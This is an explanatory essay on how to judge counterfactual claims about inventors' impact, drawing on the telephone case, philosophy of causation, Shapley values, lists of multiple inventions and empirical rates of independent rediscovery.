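# Assessing counterfactual impact claims in technology development

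## What a counterfactual impact claim says

A counterfactual impact claim is about how much difference one person, organisation or technique made to the course of a technology. Making one means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Examples are "Without her there would be no such drug" and "Any competent laboratory would have got there within the year". Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so all the evidence is indirect. People who argue over such claims often have different comparisons in mind.

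Live Science's *Who invented the telephone?* recounts that Alexander Graham Bell, who is commonly credited with the invention, was one of several people working on it. Johann Philipp Reis built a device in 1861 that turned sound into electrical pulses, though it could not carry a continuous conversation. Antonio Meucci also had a claim, which the US House of Representatives honoured in 2002, and Elisha Gray filed telephone papers at the patent office on the same day as Bell, February 14, 1876. In the historian Iwan Morus's judgement, Bell added a reliable way of turning the vibrations of a voice into a varying current and back.

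Without Bell, Gray's telephone might have gone on sale at about the same time, and by 1880 the outcome might have been indistinguishable from what actually happened. In that case Bell made no lasting difference. Or his rivals might have needed another ten years to produce the invention, which would be a timing effect. Or a lastingly different technology, or none, might have taken the telephone's place, which would be a trajectory effect. Morus gives a reason not to dismiss this last possibility. Telegraphy was big business in the 1870s, and inventors were competing to send messages more efficiently. Few of Bell's competitors cared much about transmitting the voice, which they thought an inefficient way to convey information. But this is equally consistent with a timing effect, since rivals with little interest in a problem may take longer to solve it.

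### Specifying the comparison

Removing "Bell" from history could mean removing the man, the technique, the patent, or the company that his father-in-law organised a year after the patent, and each removal has different consequences. In the 1880s Bell's lawyers won a run of cases that gave him broad rights over electrical speech communication. If Bell had invented the telephone but held no patent, Americans would still have got it when they did, but Bell would not have had a legal monopoly. Similarly, removing a whole modern company is a much bigger change than removing one product release, which leaves the staff, the plans and most of the finished work in place.

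The date of the removal matters too. A Bell who dies in infancy never teaches, experiments or talks to anyone, while a Bell who dies in early February 1876 leaves behind an assistant, a set of apparatus and some well-informed lawyers. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation dominates the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), had a rule for this: hold the past fixed until just before the change, then let events run forward. The rule forbids what Lewis called backtracking. It would be backtracking to argue that if Bell had not filed, his experiments must have failed, so the problem must have been harder than it looked, so Gray would have failed as well. (Economic historians have rules of their own about which imagined departures are plausible.)

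Deciding what to hold constant after the change is harder. The counterfactual should fix what the rivals knew, owned and wanted at the moment of the change, but let their later conduct respond to it. Gray's actual conduct after March 1876, for example, should not be held fixed, because it was partly a response to his competitor holding the patent.

The size of the impact also depends on which outcome is measured. Bell's absence might have greatly changed who grew rich from telephones but barely changed the date of the first intelligible call. Both outcomes are reasonable to measure, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

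Finally, the claim needs a next-best alternative, meaning what people would have used or built without the invention. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs, so "the effect" of a pack a day has no meaning without a stated baseline. Some philosophers build the baseline into causation itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer holds that a full causal statement has four places, in the form "this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another." Suppose Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. For the telephone, the alternative was a good and improving telegraph,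 so the relevant benefit is the telephone's advantage over telegrams and messengers, which is much less than the whole value of communicating at a distance.

A version of the question that evidence could bear on might therefore start by supposing that Bell had died on February 1, 1876, with his rivals' knowledge and goals at that time unchanged. How much later would ten thousand Americans have had a working telephone, and what would they have used in the meantime?

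### Arrival rates and expected delay

Timing effects depend mainly on the arrival rate, which is the chance per year that someone else makes the invention, given that nobody has yet. If this rate is a constant r, the probability S that the invention is still missing falls by rS dt in a short interval dt, so S(t) = e^(-rt). The expected delay, which is the average extra wait if a given inventor is removed, is the area under that curve, or 1/r years.

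With r = 0.5 the expected delay is two years. The chance that the invention is still missing after two years is e^(-1), or 37%, and after ten years it is under 1%. With r = 0.02 the expected delay is fifty years. The invention is then still missing after ten years with probability 82%, and after a century with probability 14%. (A rate of 0.5 does not mean even odds within the first year, incidentally. The chance of arrival by then is 1 - e^(-0.5), about 39%; "chance per year" is exact only for short intervals or small rates.)

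The value of a timing effect is the delay multiplied by the yearly benefit over the next-best alternative. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year more than that alternative. At r = 0.5, the expected delay is 2 years, so the inventor contributed an expected $200 million. At r = 0.02, the expected delay is 50 years and the expected contribution is $5 billion. The invention and the inventor's skill are the same in both cases, so the contribution is 25 times larger in the second only because other people were further from making the same invention.

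The rates of independent rivals add. Five teams, each with a rate of 0.1 per year, have a combined rate of 0.5, so losing one more team would lengthen the expected delay from 2 years to 2.5. A constant rate is a convenient assumption but often a bad approximation. In 1776 the arrival rate for a telephone was practically zero because nobody had the batteries, wires or theory, but by 1876 several people had all three. The rate rises while the prerequisites are still accumulating, so using an early, low value of r in 1/r overstates the delay. The removed inventor may also have changed the rivals' rate, since published results can raise it and a broad patent can lower it.

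A trajectory effect is a borderline case for this model. Either r is so low that the wait has no practical end, or a different technology eventually arrives in place of the missing one. In the second case, the expected wait, 1/r, does not measure the effect.

### Why "only timing" can still matter

Saying that something "would have happened anyway" does not settle the question of impact. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023) helps show why. Ord plots the value of humanity's situation at each moment as a curve v(t), so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future, and then examines how various changes affect that area. An advancement shifts the whole curve earlier by some interval δt. The other changes alter the curve's shape. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, a gain raises it by a fixed amount at every later time, and an enhancement multiplies its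 height.

Ord argues that a scientific discovery usually improves things only temporarily, because someone else would have made it later. It is therefore not a gain, which would be permanent, but it may be an advancement if it also brings later developments forward. An apparent speed-up may likewise be only an advancement if it would have happened later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only advanced it. Scholars still dispute whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all had it not started as it did. Ord's candidate for a truly contingent speed-up is the phonetic alphabet, which arose only once.

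An advancement can still be worth a lot. If humanity's end date is fixed by something outside its control, sliding the curve earlier removes δt years at today's level of value, v₀, and adds δt years at the final level, v_τ. The net change is roughly (v_τ - v₀)δt, which is large whenever the future is much better than the present. It does not grow with the length of the future, so Ord ranks advancements below most lasting changes to the curve's shape. If faster progress also brings the end forward by δt, no years are added at the final level, and the net change is a loss of about v₀δt. Ord therefore concludes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the general case for progress depends on how it is connected to extinction, which nobody yet understands.

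The same geometry applies to single inventions. Suppose a technology is worth $1 million in its first year and, decades later, $1 billion a year. If a two-year delay shifts the whole adoption curve two years later, then by any date after the technology has matured, people have lost two years of its mature value, about $2 billion rather than a couple of million. The loss is smaller if the delayed technology spreads faster, as sometimes happens when the infrastructure is already built and customers are waiting. Each year of the delay that it makes up reduces the loss by a year's value.

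Delay can also cause permanent losses. A vaccine that arrives two years into an epidemic cannot help the people who have already died. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the date of any one of them, which is why Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. If a timing effect puts a protective technology in place before the hazard, it may amount to a trajectory effect.

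### Two inventors, one invention

Suppose that Ada and Ben are working separately on the same device, and either would succeed alone. Ada announces hers in March. Ben, who would have finished in May, reads the news and gives up. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because Ada's work produced the device and cut off a process that would otherwise have produced it. It is still pre-emption if Ben carries on and finishes in May, when people already have Ada's device. If they finish on the same day and both devices go into use, the outcome is overdetermined in the strict sense, because both causes operate and either would have been enough. In all these cases, taking away only Ada's work would delay the device by at most two months, but taking away Ben's as well would delay it until someone else developed one.

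Such cases have caused much trouble for Lewis's starting idea, that a cause is "something that makes a difference". Ada invented the device, yet without her there would have been one by May. A later repair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to remove Ada while holding fixed the fact that Ben delivered nothing. There is then no device, so Ada counts as its cause, and by the same test Ben does not. This seems right as an account of who invented the device, but it is useless as a measure of impact, because without Ada, Ben would have delivered one.

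Fields differ on whether something that only changes when an event happens is a cause of that event. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February, and thought that common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of disease to include anything without which the disease "would not have occurred until some later time". By a definition like this, an inventor who advanced a technology by a week is one of its causes. It is safer to avoid the word "cause" and state how much later the technology would have arrived without the inventor.

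Redundancy can mislead a careful investigator too. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, point out that when people have acquired two complete sets of causes for a disease, a study may underestimate the effect of either, and a true cause may appear not to be one. Similarly, an investigator who imagines removing each inventor in turn, and finds each time that the technology would still have arrived on schedule, has shown that each inventor was replaceable, but not that the technology needed no inventors.

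### Responsibility, credit and sums that do not add up

The gap between making a difference and being responsible is awkward when a technology is harmful. In a much-discussed case from Derek Parfit, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man made the death happen any earlier. Parfit at first used such cases to reject the assumption that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act count, as Petersson (2004) describes it in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. Parfit (1988) changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He now held that the two men together acted wrongly, but that neither did so individually in the objective sense, which depends on what the acts in fact brought about. He thought that blame depends instead on what each man intended and had reason to believe. Each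 meant to kill, so each is as guilty as a successful murderer.

"Somebody else would have built it" is therefore a claim about whether the builder made a difference, and does not settle whether the builder is to blame. It is also rarely certain. Parfit argues that a person who cares only about consequences ought to hold back if doing so cannot make matters worse and there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back too.

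The credit an inventor receives can depend on factors unrelated to when the invention would have arrived without that person. Bell's fame for the telephone owes much to the courts and, by Morus's account, something to a good inventor's story and a company that long remained dominant in the United States.

The shares of an outcome that counterfactual reasoning attributes to separate causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 person-years: 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, since without it the rate would be 3. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. Both shares are correct, and they add up to 142% because some cases needed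 both causes and so count towards each share. The total has no upper limit as the number of causes grows. For example, a dozen contributors to a technology can each truthfully say that it would not exist without them.

When contributors are substitutes, their counterfactual impacts instead add up to less than their joint impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, each of whom would have invented calculus without the other. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, though their joint impact was the full value of calculus.

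The Shapley value, which Sempere recommends in place of simple counterfactuals, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Newton adds everything if he comes first and nothing if he comes second, so he and Leibniz each get half. Two donors who are both indispensable to a project worth 15 get 7.5 each, whereas the simple counterfactual would give each of them the full 15. If one employer can fill a post worth 100 with any of three equally good and otherwise idle applicants, the employer gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33. The shares always sum to the total, and equivalent contributors always get equal shares.

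Choosing the option with the highest counterfactual impact or Shapley share can make the total outcome worse. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either do separate projects worth 10 each or all join one project that is worth 100 and needs every one of them. If each maximises counterfactual impact, they all join, and the world gets 100 instead of 200. Maximising Shapley shares can also fail. Suppose a researcher can work on either a problem worth 3, which a rival will certainly solve anyway, or a neglected one worth 1. Her Shapley share is 1.5 for the first and 1 for the second, but the total is 3 if she chooses the first and 4 if she chooses the second. When other people's actions are already settled, the plain counterfactual is the better guide to what to do.

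The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders bring half a million more people to a government's vaccination clinics, and the charity's share is 250,000 of them. If one counts the government as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although nothing else has changed. The rule also requires many estimates. To give Bell a share of the telephone, one would have to estimate what Gray would have achieved alone, what Gray and Meucci would have achieved together, and so on through every combination. The simple counterfactual question about Bell requires only one such estimate, itself difficult, of what everybody else would have done without him and how soon.

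## Lists of inventions made more than once

When two people independently make the same invention, the second gives some idea of what would have happened without the first. Such a case is called a multiple, and a discovery that only one person or team is known to have made is a singleton. Scholars have collected hundreds of multiples, and people have long used these lists in arguments about history, genius and, in the legal scholar Mark Lemley's work, patents. The lists support a weaker conclusion than the one people usually draw, which is that inventions must be inevitable because so many had a second inventor.

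### From Kroeber to Merton

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber made the argument in a 1917 paper, *The Superorganic*. Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, quotes Kroeber's catalogue at length. The catalogue includes the telephone (Bell and Gray), the discovery of oxygen (Priestley and Scheele), the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier), and anaesthetics, which four men of one nationality discovered in 1845 and 1846. Kroeber thought that the patent records alone would reveal "the inexorable order that prevails in the advance of civilization". He also counted the South Pole, which two expeditions reached in one summer. The pole is an odd item to include because it already existed and the second party knew it was in a race.

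William Ogburn, a sociologist at Columbia University, and his colleague Dorothy Thomas then compiled 148 cases from histories of the sciences and of practical invention, which they published as *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Ogburn's explanation was that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The makers of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits. Once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to combine them. Ogburn also argued that need is not enough without the knowledge to meet it. People had once wanted to stop babies dying at least as urgently as they did in 1922, but they didn't know how.

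Ogburn was more cautious than the title of the list suggests. He thought the wheel had very probably been invented only once, and admitted that rolling logs and domesticated animals did not explain why. He also accepted that one could compile a striking list of inventions made only once, but considered it "of little significance", because once an invention is widely known, nobody has reason to invent it again.

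The sociologist Robert Merton took this last thought much further. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, a singleton is often a forestalled multiple, meaning that someone else was working toward the same result but, like Ben in the earlier example, stopped after hearing that it had already been reached.

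Forestalling certainly happens, but it is too convenient as a general explanation. If a second inventor counts as evidence for the theory, and the absence of one only means that the first inventor got there early, then no list could count against the theory. The theory needs separate evidence that the rivals existed.

One piece of Merton's evidence was that scientists act as though somebody is close behind them. His paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) describes their secrecy early in a project, their hurried publications and their furious disputes over who came first. He and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Freud's biographer said the subject bored Freud. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments. But it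 shows only that scientists believe they have close rivals, and they may be wrong about how close.

Henry Cavendish's case is better evidence. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, so they could not have prevented anyone else from making them, and other people later did. But Cavendish worked on popular problems. He appears at least twice in the Ogburn and Thomas list, once with Scheele and once with Lavoisier and Laplace, so his case is not a good guide to what happens to discoveries in fields where fewer people work.

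### How far apart the discoveries fell

If the second discoverer was independent, the gap between the two dates is roughly how long the discovery would have been delayed without the first. The Ogburn and Thomas list opens with sixteen cases from astronomy. In ten of them, it gives the same year for all the discoverers, such as 1611 for the four men who found sunspots. In the other six, the gaps are 6, 10, 18, 20, 41 and 93 years, though three of these depend on dates that the compilers marked as doubtful. Some of the gaps in mathematics are longer. For example, the list has Pascal deducing a theorem about hexagons in 1639, MacLaurin in about 1720 and Bessel in 1820.

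These gaps are a biased sample of delays. Someone who is five years behind will usually hear of the first discovery and stop, so there is no multiple to list. The list includes near-simultaneous cases because the news had no time to spread, and very long gaps because hardly anyone noticed the first discovery. Ogburn says that most of the widely separated cases have special explanations, and gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity went unnoticed for decades. The list is most likely to miss delays of perhaps five to twenty years in fields where people read one another's work. In those fields, the listed gaps will make the typical delay look too short.

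### Potter's count of major inventions

A list compiled by looking for multiples also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that had only one inventor. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* on his website Construction Physics, started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes only inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect. Potter kept those from 1800 to 1970, because earlier ones may be poorly documented and historians may not yet have studied later ones. This left about 190, and he looked for other inventors of each.

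He used three grades of multiple. The lowest is a description of the same basic idea, if it includes a mechanism that might have worked. The next is a serious attempt to make the thing. Wilhelm Ostwald, for instance, counts because he tried to synthesise ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, although only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded with that approach. The highest grade is a parallel success or near-success, such as the integrated circuits that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each patented in 1959.

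Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel effort of some grade, and 72 (38%) had a parallel success or near-success. Seven men in four countries, unknown to each other, discovered stainless steel. British inventors made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970. Parallel successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century, but the figures vary too much from decade to decade to be sure. He also found no great difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

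Potter argues that inventions are made more than once because the ideas behind them are often fairly obvious. Once people began to understand electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals, turn machines or make light. A pressing problem, such as miners' lamps that set off explosions, also attracts many people, who draw on the same materials and techniques.

The transistor shows why the grades matter. When Bell Labs went to patent it in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea 22 years earlier. He probably never built his device, and it would almost certainly not have worked with the materials of the time. Potter does not think Lilienfeld should share the credit for the transistor, but counts him because the patent bears on whether somebody else would have thought of it. That is reasonable, but the patent is not evidence of when somebody else would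 have made a transistor work. Given the long gap between the patents, that was evidently harder than having the idea. For questions of timing, the 72 successes and near-successes are more informative than all 105 cases.

Potter's starting list wasn't selected for multiples, but it favors famous inventions. These tend to solve problems that many people were working on, as Potter acknowledges, and scientists and inventors duplicate ordinary papers and patents far less often. Historians also study famous inventions more closely, so they find more of the runners-up. Potter's count of multiples could also be too low, because an unsuccessful attempt may leave no record, and some of the 85 inventions without a known parallel probably had one.

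A related worry is that few people would have been working on inventions whose importance nobody saw at the time, so these could easily have been missed. Potter notes that his list includes some, such as electrical induction, and that the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate a separate rate for them.

### The same invention, made independently

Anyone counting multiples has to decide when two inventions are the same. Ogburn calls this the most serious difficulty in making the list, since one person's contribution is often more complete than another's. He and Thomas kept the nebular hypothesis, though Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. They left out the circulation of the blood because they thought the contributions of Cesalpino and Harvey were too different. They kept the thermometer, which has eight claimants over several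 decades. The economist Jacob Schmookler, and later the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, objected that with definitions this loose, different inventions can be counted as one.

How closely two inventions must match to count as the same depends on the question. Charles Parsons often gets the credit for inventing the steam turbine in 1884, but Gustaf de Laval had invented a different type in 1882. De Laval's turbine counts as a match for estimating how long people would have waited for some kind of steam turbine without Parsons. For estimating what Parsons's design was worth, it is only a candidate for the next-best alternative, and someone has to work out how much worse it would have been at each job. A loose definition is most misleading about trajectory effects, because two designs that share a name may develop in very different directions.

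Independence is harder to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, which makes it durable, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it had been made. Even if he had learned nothing about the method from the sample, he would have known that rubber could be vulcanised. His success is therefore poor evidence of what he would have done without Goodyear. In other cases, nobody knows whether one inventor drew on another's work. Some people have suggested that Werner von Siemens took the idea of an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, but according to Potter, all that is known is that Siemens had access to a publication featuring Pirotsky's work. Potter generally accepted that two efforts were independent where the literature described them that way, and he excluded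 those that looked purely derivative.

The people who best know whether two inventions were independent are often the least reliable witnesses, because they have a stake in the answer. Merton describes how the psychotherapist J. L. Moreno denied that he and the psychologist Kurt Lewin had reached similar ideas about groups independently. Moreno said that Lewin's students had attended his workshops and then renamed what they learned, and he called talk of a coincidence "a shrewd device". An inventor accused of copying has just as strong a motive to claim independence.

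Two inventors who work independently of each other may still rely on the same teacher, journal or instrument maker. When both make the same invention, this shows that it would have been made even if either inventor had been absent, but it might not have been made without the source they shared.

### Apples picked blindfold

Even a perfect list with a great many true multiples would not show that the inventions were inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The chance that a particular man misses a particular apple is 999/1000, so the chance that all of them miss it is (999/1000)^1000, or about 0.368. On average, 368 apples are left untouched, 368 are picked by one man, 184 by two, and 80 by three or more.

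If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the proportion of apples that exactly k men reach for is μ^k e^(-μ)/k!, the Poisson distribution. Here μ is 1. Of the 632 apples that anyone touched, 264, or 42%, are multiples, a little more than Potter's 38%. More than a third of all the apples are still on the tree, but someone who looked only at the picked ones might suppose that the men were bound to find everything.

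The example also shows the difference between replaceability and inevitability. Sending home any one of the 632 men who shared an apple would leave the harvest unchanged, but only because another man happened to choose the same apple, whereas the harvest would be one apple smaller without any one of the other 368.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises two studies in which he tested this model. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, three discoverers and so on, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. The fit implied that the collectors had missed many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, which supports Merton's view. But it also implied that a large proportion of possible discoveries had no discoverer. Simonton concluded that luck played too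 large a part for either the inevitability theory or the "great genius" theory to be tenable. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to test explanations based on chance, genius and the spirit of the times, and found that chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

Nobody can count the untouched apples, so their number is much less certain than the good fit might suggest. Adding a thousand apples out of everyone's reach would not change a list of multiples. The estimate also depends on all the apples being equally easy to pick. With the same thousand men and thousand apples, half the apples might hang low and attract an average of 1.9 hands each, while the other half hang high and attract an average of 0.1.

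| Men reaching for the apple | All apples equally easy | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 527 |
| One | 368 | 187 |
| Two | 184 | 137 |
| Three or more | 80 | 148 |

(The last column adds up to 999 because of rounding.) The number of multiples rises only slightly, from 264 to 285, but the number of missed apples rises by almost half. Nearly all the multiples are low apples, and nearly all the high apples remain on the tree. A reader may therefore learn from a list of multiples that some inventions were close to inevitable, but learn almost nothing about the rest.

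The simple version of the model, applied to Potter's figures, gives an average of about 0.89 inventors per possible invention. At that average, 41% of the possible inventions would have gone unmade, or about 130 in addition to the 190 on his list. This is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate, because Potter's inventions were not equally easy and some of his 72 parallels were only near-successes.

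The men can also come back later for an apple that everybody missed. If the thousand attempts represent ten years of research, attempts reach each apple at an average rate of 0.1 per year. After ten years 37% of the apples are still untouched, but after fifty years less than 1% are. So whether an invention is made within a decade can be a matter of luck, even when it is practically certain to be made within fifty years, provided that people keep trying at the same rate.

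### How many people were trying

Merton made that proviso himself in 1961, when he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem, as Simonton quotes him in *Creativity in Science*. Two years later he added that historians usually know only about the scientists who succeeded, and not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Two successes would appear in the list as the same entry whether three people had tried or three hundred. Yet two successes out of three suggest that the problem was ready to be solved and a few people would have been enough, while two out of three hundred suggest that it was very hard and that a dozen people might have taken a long time to solve it.

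The number of people who attempted an invention is rarely known, but it is known for an informal test by the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon. At separate lunches, he asked eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics for a smooth function to fit data that followed one simple rule for small values and another for large ones. Simonton reports that five of the eight found an answer within minutes, and that it was Max Planck's formula for black-body radiation, the work that won Planck a Nobel Prize. If each new person has a five-in-eight chance of finding the formula, there is a 95% chance that at least one of three people will find it. But Simon had already reduced the physics problem to curve-fitting, and his colleagues may well have seen the formula before.

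Merton still thought outstanding scientists were important. He held that others would eventually rediscover what a genius had found, but that it would take many of them to do the work of that one person. Removing the genius could therefore delay many discoveries at once. A second discoverer can also matter. Some discoveries are published and ignored, and another person's announcement of the same result makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

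Merton's practical concern was with research funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication". If they concluded from the history of multiples that one grant per problem was enough, they would remove the duplication of effort that had made multiples common. In Price's orchard, halving the number of men leaves 607 apples untouched instead of 368, and sending only a hundred leaves 905.

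## How often ordinary ideas are found again

A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are unless the total number of discoveries is also known. The 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas collected would be about half of all discoveries if there had been 300, and about one in 20,000 if there had been three million. Measuring the rate requires starting with a complete set of papers, projects or patents and looking for duplicates within it.

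Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews five studies that come close to doing this. Some of the percentages below are his own calculations from their data. Most of the studies suggest that a randomly chosen idea has at most a few percent chance of being discovered independently by someone else, far below Potter's 38% for major inventions.

### Papers

The oldest of the five is the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports that he took a random sample of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities, and that 89% of them, or 1,947 people, replied. Of those, 63% said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once. This is a share of people over their careers, so we can infer little from it about any one idea unless we know how many ideas each person had worked on.

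Hagstrom also asked a more useful question, how concerned respondents were that somebody might anticipate their current research, and 1.2% chose the answer "I have already been anticipated". Clancy reasons that if the typical respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project is about 2.5%. This may be too low, because some respondents who had been anticipated would have dropped that project and answered about a new one. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would also need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of being anticipated at least once, which is probably more than most respondents had finished.

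Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, had much better records for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Before publishing a structure, a team normally has to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same or a very similar protein in that time, it can't have learned the answer from the first team's publication. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%.

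Clancy, using a 2020 version of the same paper, reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. This share will normally be lower than the share of projects that were in a race, because every race involves at least two projects but only one protein. If scientists solve a hundred proteins, three of them twice, then 3% of the proteins have more than one discoverer, but 6 of the 103 projects, or 5.8%, are in a race.

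In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein in the Protein Data Bank on March 27, 2013. A team in Leiden deposited theirs a week later. The bank released the first structure in June and the second in August. The Leiden team wrote that the position and orientation their rivals had found was "essentially identical with ours". This case comes close to showing the counterfactual directly. Without the Irvine team, other scientists would have had the structure about two months later.

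Hill and Stein left out races that ended in a tie or in which the releases were less than two weeks apart, so their count omits some of the clearest multiples. They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the data bank's records. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and scientists who had lost a race may have been keener to answer. The gap between the estimate and the records weakens Merton's argument from the secrecy and haste of scientists, and it makes a rise in worry poor evidence of a rise in duplication. Hong and Walsh found that the share of scientists at least slightly concerned about being anticipated rose from 64% in 1966 to 74% in 1998, across three fields.

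Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in evolutionary medicine, a field that applies evolutionary biology to health. A new word there usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Clancy calculated that 3,488 new words entered the field's papers between 2007 and 2011 and appeared again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. He thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because one author may have written several papers containing the same new word. Two papers can also use the same word for unrelated purposes.

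*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) uses citations to identify papers that reported the same discovery. When scientists repeatedly cite two papers side by side in the same brackets, they are probably crediting both with one finding. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, and journals had often printed the two papers back to back. These pairs do not give a usable rate, because it is unclear how many of PubMed's 29.3 million papers were eligible. A pair could qualify only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers with readable full text cited them together. If one paper in ten was eligible, there was one pair for every 270 or so eligible papers, or about 0.4%. If one in a hundred was eligible, the rate was about 4%. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses any discovery for which one paper received nearly all the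 citations.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard says he learned a few years into this work that several other teams had begun to study overlapping ideas.

### Patents

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had filed first. When separate parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) covers 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million patents from applications filed in roughly the corresponding years, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

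Even this figure probably includes some cases that were not multiples. Only about 20% of the decisions settled who had invented first, and in 3.5% the judges found that the inventions did not actually conflict. But the rules were strict, and two pending applications generally had to be filed no more than three months apart. If a one-year window had caught four times as many cases, the rate would still have been under 0.1%.

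The interferences also show that it is hard to be sure two inventors worked independently. Ganguli and colleagues found that the opposing inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as other pairs of inventors from the same field and period. In one case, two parties in Irvine had each used an electrical discharge to help attach the supporting struts of an artificial lens for the eye. Larry Blake had the method working in August 1987, and a team at the company Allergan had it working by December. But Blake had been a consultant at Allergan until April of that year, and an employee testified that there were "no secrets" in its research department. The method would have arrived about four months later without Blake, but he might not have invented it if Allergan had not been running its own project.

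### From a yearly chance to a twenty-year wait

For counterfactual claims, whether anyone else would ever have had the idea matters more than whether someone had it in the same year. Clancy uses the chance of rediscovery within a year to estimate the chance over a longer period. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a project, during which the chance of somebody else publishing the idea is 2–3%, then drops it and tells nobody. If the yearly chance stays the same, the probability that the idea is still unpublished is 97–98% after one more year and 54–67% after twenty (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). In the terms used earlier, the arrival rate is about 0.02 to 0.03 and the expected delay is 33 to 50 years.

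If the project takes two years and the 2–3% covers both years, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years rises to 74–82%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years is 98%.

Clancy thinks his estimate may overstate the chance of rediscovery, but it could also understate it, because the 3% that Hill and Stein found covers only the wait between submission and publication. If that wait is four months, the yearly chance is nearly 9%, and the probability that nobody has published after twenty years is 0.97^60, or 16%. That figure is probably too low for most science, since the 3% comes from structural biology, where problems are well defined and have one right answer. But because the result depends so heavily on the assumed window, the 54–67% should not be taken as a measurement.

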